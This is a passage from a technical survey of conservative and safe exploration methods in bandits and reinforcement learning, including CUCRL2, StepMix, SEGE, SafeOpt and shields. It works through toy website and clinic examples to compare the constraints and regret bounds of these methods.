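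DUET's regret against the best action is of order √(n/p), multiplied by powers of log n, even if an opponent chooses the losses after seeing the agent's probabilities (but not the action it draws). If the losses are random with a fixed distribution and one action is clearly best, the same algorithm's regret grows only like a power of log n, and the agent doesn't have to know which case it is in. In the example with 10,000 rounds, however, the logarithms multiply √n by about 6,900 before any other constants, so the bound is of little use for runs of that length.

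## When actions change the situation: reinforcement learning

In a bandit problem, an action affects the reward in its own round but not the rewards available later. In many other problems, it affects both. A Markov decision process models this with a set of states. In each round, the agent observes the current state and chooses an action. The mean reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. A bandit problem is the special case with one state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning means learning a good policy from experience, so the agent has a default policy instead of a default action.

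Suppose most of Zonlex's visitors come from a search engine, and how many come depends on the site's standing there. Zonlex can show its default page or a pushy one full of pop-ups.

| Standing | Page | Mean reward | Next standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | default | 0.5 | good |
| Good | pushy | 0.8 | warning |
| Warning | default | 0.3 | good with probability 0.2, otherwise warning |
| Warning | pushy | 0.4 | ban |
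| Ban | either | 0 | ban |

With α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 per round, so by the bandit arithmetic the pushy page adds 0.35 to the budget. But the site is then under a warning, which lasts five rounds on average if Zonlex returns to the default. The default earns only 0.3 in each of those rounds, so the budget falls by 0.15 per round. On average, the pushy page and the warning that follows reduce the budget by 0.4 in total. The earlier proof that the default is always permitted no longer works, because it assumed that a default round always earns μ0.

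A ban is worse because it lowers the budget by 0.45 every round from then on. If Zonlex first played the default for 9,000 rounds, the 450 saved would last 1,000 rounds under a ban, and after that the total would stay below the floor permanently. In a run of known length, Zonlex could avoid ending below the floor only if the ban came in the last tenth. In a run without a fixed end, no amount of saving is enough. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't rule out that its first trial leads to such a trap, so any guarantee needs an assumption about those probabilities.

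### Four ways to state the constraint

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) considers four versions of the conservative constraint for this setting and rejects three.

The simplest version replaces each action's mean with the long-run average reward of the policy in use, which can be far from what the policy earns in the short run. The default's long-run average is 0.5 even if it starts under a warning, because the warning eventually lifts. Suppose Zonlex repeatedly shows the pushy page once and then the default until the warning lifts. Each cycle averages six rounds and earns 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.3, or 0.38 per round. If the agent switches to the default policy after each pushy round, the constraint counts its reward as 0.38 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.88. That is above the floor of 2.7, although the agent earned only 2.3.

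A constraint on realised rewards would compare the agent's actual total reward with the default's. As in bandit problems, even the best policy can violate it through bad luck, which here affects the states as well as the rewards. Garcelon and colleagues reject an extra allowance of order √t because it would loosen the constraint over time, although the tolerance soon becomes larger than this allowance.

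The third version averages the agent's total over every way its run could have gone, including what it would have learned and chosen in each case. This properly accounts for the states, but the agent sees only one run, so it can't check the average. It could simulate its own learning in an estimated model, but the model's errors add up from round to round, so the estimated average gets worse as the run gets longer.

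The fourth version, which Garcelon and colleagues adopt, holds the agent's choices fixed. If π₁, …, πₜ are the policies it used in rounds 1 to t, the constraint is

E[ total reward | π₁, …, πₜ ] ≥ (1−α) · E[ total reward | default in every round ],

with both averages taken from the same starting state. We can picture running the same sequence of policies again from the beginning with fresh luck. On average, these repeats must earn at least 90% of what the default would have earned. The agent can estimate this from its data, and the guarantee holds with high probability. But it says nothing about the state the agent is actually in. A company whose site has had an unlucky series of warnings may be well below the floor while the average over repeats is above it.

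### CUCRL2

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, builds on UCRL2, the counterpart of UCB for Markov decision processes. It follows one policy throughout each phase of many rounds. At the start of each phase, it does the following:

1. From all data so far, including default rounds, it computes confidence bounds for every mean reward and transition probability. Together these define a set of plausible models.
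2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average in any plausible model. This is the UCRL2 proposal.
3. It computes the lowest long-run average, g, that the same policy has in any plausible model.
4. It computes a certified budget for a phase with this policy. If the result is non-negative, it plays the proposal for the phase, and otherwise the default.
5. The phase ends when the agent has used some action in some state more often than in all earlier phases together, or when the phase is one round longer than the previous one.

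The safety test needs the last condition. In a bandit problem the agent commits for only one round, but here the test must account for how long the agent might have to follow a bad policy.

The certified budget adds up T·g − s over all phases, including the proposed one, where T is the length of the phase. For a default phase, g is μ0, the default's long-run average. The start-up charge s is needed because a phase may begin in a poor state. It is the largest difference that the starting state can make to the policy's total reward. The agent then subtracts the floor, (1−α)·(μ0·t + s₀), where s₀ is the default's own start-up charge. (The printed test omits the factor 1−α for past phases, so default rounds would add nothing to the budget. It also omits the proposal's start-up charge. The proof includes both.)

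In the Zonlex example without the ban, starting under a warning lowers the default action's reward by 0.2 per round for five rounds, so the start-up charge is 1. A default phase of T rounds therefore adds 0.05T − 1 to the certified budget, and phases shorter than 20 rounds reduce it. If each phase is one round longer than the last, the first trial comes after 58 default phases, or about 1,700 rounds, whereas conservative UCB made its first trial in round 10. Several default phases in a row amount to one long phase and need only one charge. Charging them once would allow the first trial after about 250 rounds.

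### What ergodicity buys

To exclude traps, Garcelon and colleagues assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that the agent eventually reaches every state again whatever policy it follows. Two numbers measure how long this takes. The diameter D is the average time the fastest policy needs to get between the two states hardest to connect. The worst-case diameter Υ is the corresponding time for the slowest policy, and a permanent ban makes it infinite.

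The assumption excludes much more than traps. Zonlex's default violates it because it keeps the site in good standing and so never returns to a warning. UCRL2 needs only a milder condition, that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. CUCRL2 needs the stronger assumption because it has to put a lower limit on the reward of any policy it has tried, and a bad policy may stay in poor states for a long time.

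Leaving out logarithms and terms that matter only in short runs, the regret after n rounds is of order

DS√(An) + Δ0·(D+Υ)·√(SAn) / (αμ0),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and the default's start-up charge is no larger than D+Υ. The first term is UCRL2's own regret and the second comes from the default rounds. In bandits the number of default rounds stops growing, apart from logarithms, but here the bound grows like √n. The number of phases is itself of order √(SAn), each phase can bring a start-up charge of up to Υ, and each default round earns back only αμ0.

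Garcelon and colleagues conclude that the constraint doesn't compromise learning, because both terms grow like √n. The growth rates are the same, but if Υ is much larger than D, the second term can dominate however long the run is. They leave open whether the ergodicity assumption and the dependence on Υ are necessary.

### Warehouses and machines

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on an inventory problem in which a manager orders stock each month for a warehouse with room for six items. The default policy reorders up to four items and earns 0.565 per month on average, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. They averaged results over 100 runs of 70,000 months each. CUCRL2's regret at first grew as fast as the default's. The algorithm then alternated between exploration and the default, and finally behaved like UCRL2. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint at any tolerance tested, whereas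 UCRL2 often did in the first 15,000 months, especially when the tolerance was small.

A harder test was to maintain a system of several machine components, with 121 states and four actions. The default policy earned 0.82 per round and the best policy 0.89, and the tolerance was only 0.1%. UCRL2 was below the floor 53% of the time in the first 140,000 rounds and caused several complete system failures, while CUCRL2 was never below it. The default helped CUCRL2 because it chose a random action 30% of the time, which provided data about the alternatives while CUCRL2 built up its budget.

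The theory doesn't fully cover these results. The experiments revalued past policies with the latest data, which improves the budget estimate but invalidates the regret proof. The warehouse also isn't ergodic, since a manager who never orders runs out of stock and never sees a full warehouse again.

### Episodes that start afresh

The bandit arithmetic applies again if the agent returns to the same starting state after every H rounds. Each block of H rounds, called an episode, then counts as one round of a bandit problem, and each policy counts as an action whose mean reward is the policy's average total reward per episode. From here on, n is the number of episodes, and μ0 and Δ0 refer to totals per episode.

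Suppose Zonlex runs a new site for each ten-round campaign, and each site starts in good standing. The default earns 5 per campaign and the floor rises by 4.5, so each default campaign adds 0.5 to the budget. As in the original example, nine of them build up enough budget to cover one that earns nothing. A ban now lasts at most until the next campaign. The fresh start also changes the best policy, which is now to show the default for nine rounds and the pushy page in the tenth, when the warning comes too late to matter. This policy earns 5.3 per campaign.

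With two pages, three states and ten rounds, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, policies that fix one page for each state and round. Testing them separately would be impractical, but they all depend on the same transition probabilities and rewards, so data from one policy help to evaluate the others. Garcelon and colleagues give an algorithm for this case, which we can call conservative UCB-VI after the method it modifies. To find a lower limit on a policy's total reward, the agent works backwards from the last round of the episode, subtracting an allowance for uncertainty at each step. It explores if the sum of these lower limits and the known value of its default episodes is at least the floor.

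An experiment with this method used a small grid with a goal and a pit, in episodes of ten steps. The default policy took a path around the pit, and the tolerance was 5%. Unconstrained UCB-VI was below the floor in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

Yang and colleagues use the same quadratic argument for the required budget here. The regret is of order √(Xn) + Y·Δ0/(αμ0·(αμ0+Δ0)), up to logarithmic factors, with the following values of X and Y.

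| Problem | Result | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Lower bound | SAH³ | SAH³ |
| Tabular | Budget-Exploration and LCBCE | SAH³ | SAH³ |
| Tabular | Conservative UCB-VI | SAH³ | S²AH⁵ |
| Low-rank | Lower bound | d²H³ | d²H³ |
| Low-rank | Budget-Exploration and LCBCE | d³H⁴ | d³H⁴ |

In a tabular problem the agent learns about each state separately. In a low-rank problem, mean rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, so there can be infinitely many states.

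For the ten-round campaigns, SAH³ is 6,000 and S²AH⁵ is 1.8 million. With Δ0 = 0.3 and αμ0 = 0.5, and leaving out logarithms and all constants except the quadratic argument's factor of 1/4, the improved count gives 3,750 default campaigns and the older one gives more than a million. The settings differ slightly, because Yang and colleagues allow the transition probabilities to change within an episode, which makes learning harder, but the improvement is still real. In low-rank problems, the bounds differ by a factor of dH in the penalty. This gap comes from the unconstrained algorithm they use, so a better algorithm would also reduce the penalty.

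### A floor for every episode

A budget that carries over between episodes lets the agent perform badly for a whole episode. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) prevent this by requiring the policy in each episode to have an expected total reward of at least a fixed floor, regardless of how much the agent saved in earlier episodes.

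The agent can still explore by mixing policies. If Zonlex knows nothing about an alternative policy, it can use that policy with probability 0.1 in each campaign and the default otherwise. Even if the alternative earns nothing, the expected reward is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, which meets the floor. As the agent learns, it can give the alternative more weight. StepMix, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, builds a series of policies that lead from the default to the optimistic proposal. When the proposal isn't yet safe, StepMix mixes two policies from the series.

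The penalty is of order SAH³Δ0/(αμ0)², which exceeds the lower bound for the weaker constraint by a factor of (αμ0+Δ0)/(αμ0). Li and colleagues call this a small constant factor. It is 1.6 in the campaign example but would be 7 at a tolerance of 1%. The constraint sets a floor on the expected total reward, so it does not fully protect the robot in their main example, which must not damage itself while it learns to walk. A robot that explores in one episode out of ten could still fall in that episode.

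A default close to the limit leaves little room for such mixing. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore uses the initial default to search for a safer one. If the largest safety margin of any policy is ρ, the search finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 after at most about H²S²A/ρ² exploratory episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. During the search, the agent mixes exploration with the initial default so that it meets all constraints in every episode.

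### Staying close to the default at every step

Some systems can't wait for the end of an episode. A data centre that overheats at noon gains nothing from a cool evening. Jianyi Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, separate rewards from costs and limit the cumulative cost after every step h of every episode:

agent's cost ≤ (1+α) × (default's cost) + b·h,

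where b is a fixed allowance per step. The constraint must hold with certainty, for every possible course of events. The agent therefore has to respect a comparison it can't observe, because its own actions have led to different states from those the default would have reached.

The solution assumes that costs, next states and the default's actions change by at most known multiples of any change in the state or action. It also assumes that a known function limits how far apart the default's later states can be when it starts from two different states. Under these smoothness assumptions, a deviation of size x from the default's action adds at most Γx to the cost over the rest of the episode, where Γ combines the immediate effect with all the later ones.

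The agent keeps a reserve D, which starts at αc + b, where c is the lowest possible cost per step. It may deviate by x if Γx ≤ D. If the learned policy proposes a larger deviation, the agent takes the nearest permitted action. The reserve then becomes the larger of

D + αc + b − Γx and R + αc + b.

R is a new estimate based on the costs observed so far. It equals 1+α times a lower limit on what the default would have cost, minus the actual cost and the possible later effects of past deviations. Taking the larger value lets the agent benefit when its deviations turn out to be less harmful than it had allowed for.

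If all the proportions are 1 and differences between states halve at every step, Γ is about 5 early in a long episode. With α = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 1, the reserve grows by 0.1 per step, so the agent may deviate by 0.02 in the first step, or by 0.2 in the tenth if it has followed the default until then. If the differences never faded, as under a permanent ban, Γ would be about 200 with 100 steps left. The agent would then have to follow the default for 2,000 steps to save enough for a deviation of size 1, so the rule effectively forbids traps.

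This certainty can keep lowering reward however many episodes the learner runs. Regret over n episodes grows only like √n compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, but it can grow in proportion to n compared with the best unconstrained policy, because the reserve starts again from almost nothing in every episode. Jianyi Yang and colleagues call their bound on this loss inevitable. Some loss is inevitable whenever the best unconstrained policy breaks the constraint, but they prove only an upper limit on its size.

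They tested the method on scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions, with delays as the cost and a default that minimised delays. The simulation used Californian renewable energy data and demand data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their algorithm never broke the constraint, and neither did a random policy under the same reserve rule, so safety didn't depend on what the agent had learned. A competing method that limited only the average cost broke the constraint in 27.5% of cases at α = 2 and 58.6% at α = 6. The rate probably rose because that method's limit was looser at α = 6 too. These tolerances are very generous, since the agent's cost could be three times the default's at α = 2 and seven times at α = 6, plus 2 per step in both cases. But without any constraint the worst cost was 5,016, compared with 35 for the default.

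### Judging the default from the state the agent would reach

An agent can estimate what the default could still achieve after a proposed action, instead of limiting every deviation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the default. It takes the action only if the sum is below the episode's cost limit.

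If its model allows for a ban, Zonlex's agent would have to count all the income it would lose to one before showing the pushy page while under a warning. The total depends on how much weight the agent gives to the future. SOOPER discounts later costs, and at a discount of 1% per round, losing 0.5 in every future round adds up to only 50. The test could therefore permit even a permanent ban if the limit is high enough.

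The agent tries riskier behaviour in a learned simulation. A simulated run ends when the default would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the default would collect from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that require the default whenever something better is safe. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every episode if the model's confidence bounds are valid and the default is safe under every plausible model. They report that SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods in simulations, and they also tested it on real hardware.

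A default that works well in ordinary conditions may be useless in the states that exploration leads to. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studied this with simulated walking robots and a separate recovery policy that takes over when the robot is at risk of falling. With poor recovery policies, one type of robot failed to learn its task and fell about three times as often as it did under PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no recovery policy. *SafeExplorer* therefore recommends measuring, before training begins, how often a recovery policy prevents a fall. On a four-legged robot with a better recovery policy, after 16 million steps the agent still relied on it slightly, and keeping it available limited the number of falls.

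## Comparison with other methods of safe exploration

Many methods of safe exploration keep no running budget. We can compare them on one small problem. A clinic treats one patient per round. Its standard treatment, the default, has a mean reward of 0.5. There are also two new drugs. One has a mean reward of 0.6, and the other does serious harm, which the clinic values at −100. The clinic doesn't know which is which. It knows only that no drug has a mean reward below −100. The tolerance is again 10%, so the floor rises by 0.45 per round.

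Under the conservative constraint, the clinic has to save before it tries either drug. After T0 default rounds and one trial that turns out as badly as possible, its total must still reach the floor:

0.5·T0 − 100 ≥ 0.45·(T0 + 1), so T0 ≥ 100.45/0.05 = 2,009.

The first trial is therefore in round 2,010. If the clinic picks the harmful drug, its total drops to 904.5, exactly the floor, and it must use the default for another 2,009 rounds before its next trial. If it picks the good one, that single trial raises the drug's lower limit from −100 to about −1.4, assuming noise of standard deviation 1 and limits two standard deviations wide. Nearly all of the reserve is then free again. After 37 more default rounds, the clinic could try the other drug, and would lose 100.

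### Small steps around a safe action

A per-round constraint requires every single action to have a mean of at least (1−α)μ0, here 0.45. Savings count for nothing, so no amount of waiting would let the clinic give a patient a full dose of an untested drug. But suppose it can combine treatments, and the reward of a combination is the weighted average of its parts. A share w of an untested drug is then safe if

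(1−w)·0.5 − 100·w ≥ 0.45, so w ≤ 0.05/100.5 = 1/2,010.

The clinic can give this tiny share to its first patient. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) builds its algorithm, SEGE, on such steps. In an exploratory round, SEGE mixes a known safe action with a random one. The random action's share can be at most αμ0 divided by the largest possible difference in mean reward between two actions. As the data accumulate, SEGE certifies better actions and explores around those instead of the default. It plays the action that currently looks best only if that action's lower limit is above the floor and the agent has learned enough about every direction.

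Learning through small steps is slow because noise obscures the effect of a tiny share. By a rough calculation with the same noise and limits, the clinic would need about 19,000 rounds to certify a full dose if it tested only the good drug. It would learn very little in the first 1,600 rounds. After that, the worst case would halve and the permitted share would double about every 2,200 rounds. The saving method needed 2,009 rounds and one trial.

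With the harmful drug, the clinic needs about 1,600 patients on the smallest share to learn that the drug is worse than the default. Each patient loses 0.05, for a total of 80. In a full trial, one person would have lost 100.5.

Any agent that meets the per-round floor also meets the conservative constraint, because if every reward is high enough, so is their sum. The reverse is false, as Khezeli and Bitar show by simulating SEGE alongside CLUCB, the budget-based algorithm for linear rewards. Actions were points in a disc, the default was worth 2.24, the best action 2.4, and the tolerance was 20%. Over 250 runs, SEGE never fell below the per-round floor, but CLUCB did early on. The tradeoff was that SEGE's regret grew faster at first.

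SEGE's theorem allows a number of exploratory rounds that grows like √n. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, reduce this growth to logarithmic. The best action is worth at least as much as the default, so it lies at least αμ0 + Δ0 above the floor. Once the agent's estimates are accurate enough relative to that distance, the best action passes the safety test, and the agent can behave like an ordinary learning algorithm.

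They summarise the number of exploratory rounds as growing like 1/α⁴. Their theorem gives this rate only if the agent can't rule out that the default is the best action. If it knows the gap, the dominant term is proportional to

1 / (α²·(αμ0 + Δ0)²).

The first α² appears because the permitted share is proportional to α and the information from a step is proportional to the square of the step's size. With μ0 = 0.5 and Δ0 = 0.1, halving the tolerance from 10% to 5% multiplies this term by 5.8. The same change multiplies CLUCB's penalty by only 2.4, because an agent with savings can take full-sized steps however small its tolerance is.

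Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, use no default action. They assume that a zero action is safe and that the unknown weights have a limited size, so a small region around zero must also be safe. The agent tries random actions in that region for a fixed period, then chooses optimistically among the actions that are safe under every plausible set of weights.

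Their regret bound is of order √n if the best action is known to lie some distance inside the safety limit. If it lies exactly on the limit, the agent can never certify it as safe and must always choose an action slightly inside the limit. After T random rounds the remaining error is about 1/√T, so the regret is about T + n/√T, which is smallest when T is of order n^(2/3). In a run of a million rounds, that means 10,000 random rounds and a further loss of about 10,000 from staying inside the limit, compared with √n = 1,000. A floor defined relative to a default avoids this problem because the best action is always at least αμ0 above it.

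Several clinics with related patients could share what they learn. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* covers this case, with a per-round floor for every task. Suppose 100 clinics each need to learn 50 weights, and each clinic's weights are a combination of the same two patterns. The clinics would have to estimate 5,000 numbers if they learned separately, but only about 300 if they learned the patterns together. Each clinic starts by mixing its default with random actions, as in SEGE. The analysis assumes the agent's actions look like independent random draws, which fits the first stage but not the later ones, where the agent picks whatever looks best.

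### When actions cannot be mixed

Some actions, such as showing a web page or performing an operation, can't be divided and mixed in small proportions. For these, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, choose one action at random instead. The clinic gives an untested drug with probability 1/2,010 and the standard treatment otherwise. Averaged over this random choice, every round meets the floor, including the first.

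The lottery gives the untested drug to one patient in 2,010, which is also the most the budget allows while nothing is known about the drug. The difference is that the clinic doesn't have to wait before trying the drug, so it may be unlucky in the first week. The patient who draws the drug gets the full dose, so the "per-round" guarantee gives this patient very little protection. Pacchiano and colleagues choose this weaker guarantee deliberately, because they find that requiring every action to meet the constraint with high probability often makes an agent too cautious.

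Their setting has a separate cost for each action, such as side effects, and a limit on its mean. For K separate actions, the regret is of order √(Kn) multiplied by

(1 − default's reward) / (limit − default's cost).

If the default earns 0.5 and its cost is 0.05 below the limit, this factor is 10. It multiplies the regret of the whole run, while a tight tolerance in Conservative UCB adds a penalty that hardly grows with n. Much of the difference arises because an agent with a budget can save slack from early default rounds and use it for later tests, while an agent under a per-round limit starts each round with the same small allowance.

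### Limits on the harm that occurs

The constraints so far limit the mean result of an action. A patient may still have a much worse reaction than the average, especially if strong doses also have less predictable effects. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the cost that actually occurs. In their model a dose multiplies both the mean cost and the noise by a known factor g between 0 and 1. The agent may choose the dose if

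g × (mean cost at full dose + κ·√(2·ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit,

where κ measures the noise. The actual cost then stays within the limit with probability at least 1−δ. Since the mean cost is unknown, the agent uses the highest value that its data allow.

Suppose a full dose has a mean cost of 0.2, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the limit is 0.5. A rule that limits only the mean cost permits the full dose, although the actual cost would exceed the limit for 38% of patients. With δ = 1%, the stricter rule permits at most g = 0.15 of the full dose, and the cost then exceeds the limit for about one patient in a thousand.

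In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the actual cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds under this rule, compared with 13% to 24%, depending on the limit, under a rule that constrains only the mean cost. The guarantee applies to each round separately, though, so δ = 1% would permit about 100 violations in 10,000 rounds.

The method learns quickly from small doses because it assumes that noise shrinks in proportion to the dose. The agent can then divide the observed cost by g and recover the cost of a full dose with the usual amount of noise. Under this assumption, a dose of one two-thousandth is as informative as a full one, and the 19,000 rounds in the earlier calculation would fall to about 180. But much of the noise in a real trial, such as measurement error or an unrelated illness, doesn't shrink with the dose.

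### Expanding a safe set by smoothness

Sometimes the agent knows only that similar actions have similar results. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, uses this knowledge to work outwards from a few actions known to be safe. If the mean reward can change by at most L per unit of distance, the agent may add an action at distance x from a safe one when

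(lower limit of the safe action) − L·x ≥ floor.

Suppose the clinic's treatments are settings on a dial from 0 to 10, the default is setting 2, and L is 0.1. Once the clinic knows that the default has a mean of 0.5, it can add every setting within 0.5 of it, since 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is the floor. If it then tests setting 2.5 and finds a mean of 0.52, it can go 0.7 further, to setting 3.2. In each round, SafeOpt tries the setting with the most uncertain mean among the safe ones that might be the best or might extend the safe set. With high probability, it never tries a setting whose mean is below the floor, and it ends up close to the best setting it could have reached in this way.

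If setting 8 is worth 0.6 but the settings around 5 are below the floor, SafeOpt never crosses them to reach setting 8. An agent with savings could try it directly. If setting 5 were as bad as −100, L would have to be at least 33.5, and the first step could be no longer than 0.0015. The clinic's original problem has two unrelated drugs with no defined distance between them, so SafeOpt would give the standard treatment forever.

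Sui and colleagues applied SafeOpt to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt gets its limits from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at each setting from nearby observations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. To turn this uncertainty into valid limits, the agent needs a bound on the "norm" of the reward function, a measure of how irregular the function is.

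Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they know about a machine. As far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proven width with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. In their experiments, a wrong bound on the norm led to significant safety violations. For safety, their alternative, LoSBO, relies only on L and a bound on the noise, which an engineer can sometimes get from physics or a good simulation.

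*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that this is no easier, since L is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. It proposes estimating the norm from the data and gives a proof of safety. Either way, the agent must assume something about places it hasn't visited. The budget approach needs to know only the lowest possible reward, because it doesn't predict whether a trial will go well.

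### Limits on each episode

Constrained Markov decision processes extend limits on cost to problems where actions change the state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward per episode among those whose expected total cost is within the limit. Methods differ in how much they let the agent exceed the limit while it learns. Some let the total violation grow like √n over n episodes. Others keep every episode within the limit, with high probability, by choosing at random between a new policy and a safe default.

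*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* gives the exact odds. If the default costs at most c₀, the limit is c and the new policy might cost as much as w, the agent follows the new policy with probability

(c − c₀) / (w − c₀).

For the clinic, an episode is a course of treatment and its cost is the harm it causes. With c₀ = 0, c = 0.05 and w = 100, the clinic tries the new policy in one episode out of 2,000. As the agent learns more about the policy, w falls and the clinic can try it more often.

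The method lowers its regret bound by first searching for a safer default. If the original default has a margin of d and the largest possible margin is ρ, the regret over n episodes is of order √n/ρ + 1/(dρ), leaving out other factors, and no safe algorithm can improve on this order. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, this comes to 2,200, compared with 100,000 if the method relied on the original default throughout. An earlier algorithm starts without a safe policy and finds one itself, but exceeds the limit by a total amount of order 1/ρ⁴ while doing so.

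As with StepMix, the limit applies only to the average over the randomly drawn policies, so a patient assigned a harmful policy follows it for the whole episode.

### Budgets that are only spent

In "bandits with knapsacks", the agent has a fixed budget for costs that it can never refill. Li and Stoltz (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model*, describe a bank that offers customers discounts on loans. A discount costs money only if the customer accepts. The bank knows what each discount would cost and earn, but has to learn how likely customers are to accept it. Since no single cost is above 1, the bank is certain to stay within its budget B if it stops offering discounts as soon as total costs pass B − 1.

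Suppose we apply this to the clinic, with a cost of 1 for each use of the harmful drug, a cost of 0 for the default and B set to 5. The clinic may then harm up to five patients, and these could be the first five it treats. Using the default does not raise this limit, even over a thousand rounds.

The typical regret bound is (opt/B)·√n, where opt is the highest expected total reward that a fixed policy can earn in n rounds within the budget B. The default alone earns 0.5 per round, so with B = 5 the bound is at least 0.1·n·√n, which exceeds n in any run of more than 100 rounds. The bound is useful only if the budget grows with the length of the run. With B = n/10 and opt = 0.5n, it would be 5√n.

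An experiment with a fixed safety allowance, as in *SHPRR*, also starts with all its credit. The clinic would need an allowance of 100.5 to give the first untested dose, but it would not need any default rounds first. A fixed allowance suits a trial with a fixed end, whose sponsor has accepted a given total loss. A survival bandit starts with limited capital too, but it usually has no safe action to fall back on.

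Unlike all of these, the conservative constraint permits a loss that grows with the number of rounds. After a million rounds, it allows the clinic to be 50,000 behind the default. A manager who wants to limit the total loss would have to choose one of the fixed budgets.

### Shields and supervisors

A shield is a separate check that replaces certain actions with safe ones before the agent carries them out. It may use a list of forbidden combinations, a physical model or a learned one. SOOPER, designed by Wendl and colleagues, works this way when it hands control to the default. A shield with the right information would stop the harmful drug in the first round, without savings or small steps. But a list that doesn't mention the drug gives no protection, and one that forbids every unfamiliar drug also blocks the good one.

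The clinic could also ask a supervisor, such as a pharmacologist who can predict a drug's effects from its chemistry. A reliable answer replaces the whole search, so even an expensive question may be worth asking. But the answer has to be very reliable. Suppose an approved drug is as good as the default if the supervisor is right and worth −100 if the supervisor is wrong. A single full dose meets the per-round floor on average only if the chance of a mistake is at most 1/2,010.

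Savings make a less reliable supervisor useful. After 200 default rounds the clinic has a budget of 10. If it accepts a guarantee that averages over the supervisor's possible mistakes, it can now try an approved drug with a chance of harm of up to 10%:

10 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 100 − 0.45 = 0.

Neither a shield nor a supervisor competes directly with the budget approach, since both bring in knowledge that the agent's own data can't provide.

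### One very large loss

The most serious objection to a reward budget is that it can permit a disaster. The clinic may knowingly risk a loss of 100 in round 2,010 because it has given 2,009 patients the standard treatment. In general, if an action can return −M, its first trial requires

(M + (1−α)·μ0) / (αμ0)

default rounds. A tolerance of 1% raises the number from 2,009 to 20,099. Valuing the harm at −10,000 instead of −100, at the original tolerance, raises it to 200,009. Stricter settings like these postpone the trial but never forbid it. Any finite value for a death amounts to a number of uneventful rounds after which the constraint allows the agent to risk one.

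The constraint protects total reward, and it works well when the total is what matters, as with a company's revenue. A defender could argue that it was never meant to prevent individual losses like these. It also makes dangerous trials rare and delays them, because they require a lot of slack, and other evidence may be available by then. But this is a weak defence if even one such trial is unacceptable.

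A better reply is to add a second rule, such as letting the agent spend its budget only on actions whose worst result is tolerable, say −1, which would need 29 default rounds. The clinic would then have to rule out anything worse by other means, such as laboratory tests, before either drug became eligible. SEGE goes further by meeting both kinds of constraint at once, but it learns more slowly. If the harm continues forever, like the permanent ban in the reinforcement learning example, no amount of saving is enough, so an added rule is necessary.

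### Savings that belong to other people

Even if the numbers are right and the total stays above the floor, the patient in round 2,010 gets no benefit from the clinic's earlier successes. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, make this objection to all constraints on totals. They argue that alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses does no good in a clinical trial.

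In an example from Chen and colleagues, one drug has a benefit of 1/2 and no risk, and a second has a benefit of 1 and a risk of 1. If the average risk may be at most 10%, the best plan gives the second drug to 10% of patients for as long as the clinic exists. A lottery that applies the limit to each round has the same result. Chen and colleagues add that a running constraint like that of Wu and colleagues would have similar problems if it applied to risk.

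This example depends on the harmful drug also being the more effective one. In a conservative bandit, reward is the only measure, so a harmful action is one with a low reward, and the agent has no reason to keep choosing it. The number of times UCB plays a clearly inferior alternative grows only logarithmically with n, while the permitted loss grows linearly, so the agent leaves most of that loss unused. The objection is therefore strongest when benefit and harm are separate quantities, in which case a budget for their sum is unsuitable.

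The method that Chen and colleagues propose doesn't protect the first patients either. It treats every action as safe until the data show otherwise and tries each one at the start, so in the clinic it would give the harmful drug to one of the first three patients. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of unsafe choices grows only logarithmically in n. The method is reasonable if a few small violations are acceptable, as they suppose for side effects such as nausea, but otherwise a budget is better.

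One could instead keep a separate budget for each person. A patient with a chronic illness who takes a drug every day might accept a bad day after many good ones, and the budget would then compensate the same person who had the bad day. If each patient receives only one treatment, nobody builds up credit, and the rule forbids all trials of uncertain drugs. Clinical research deals with this problem through consent, which no budget formula can replace.

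### Rewards that are unbounded or change

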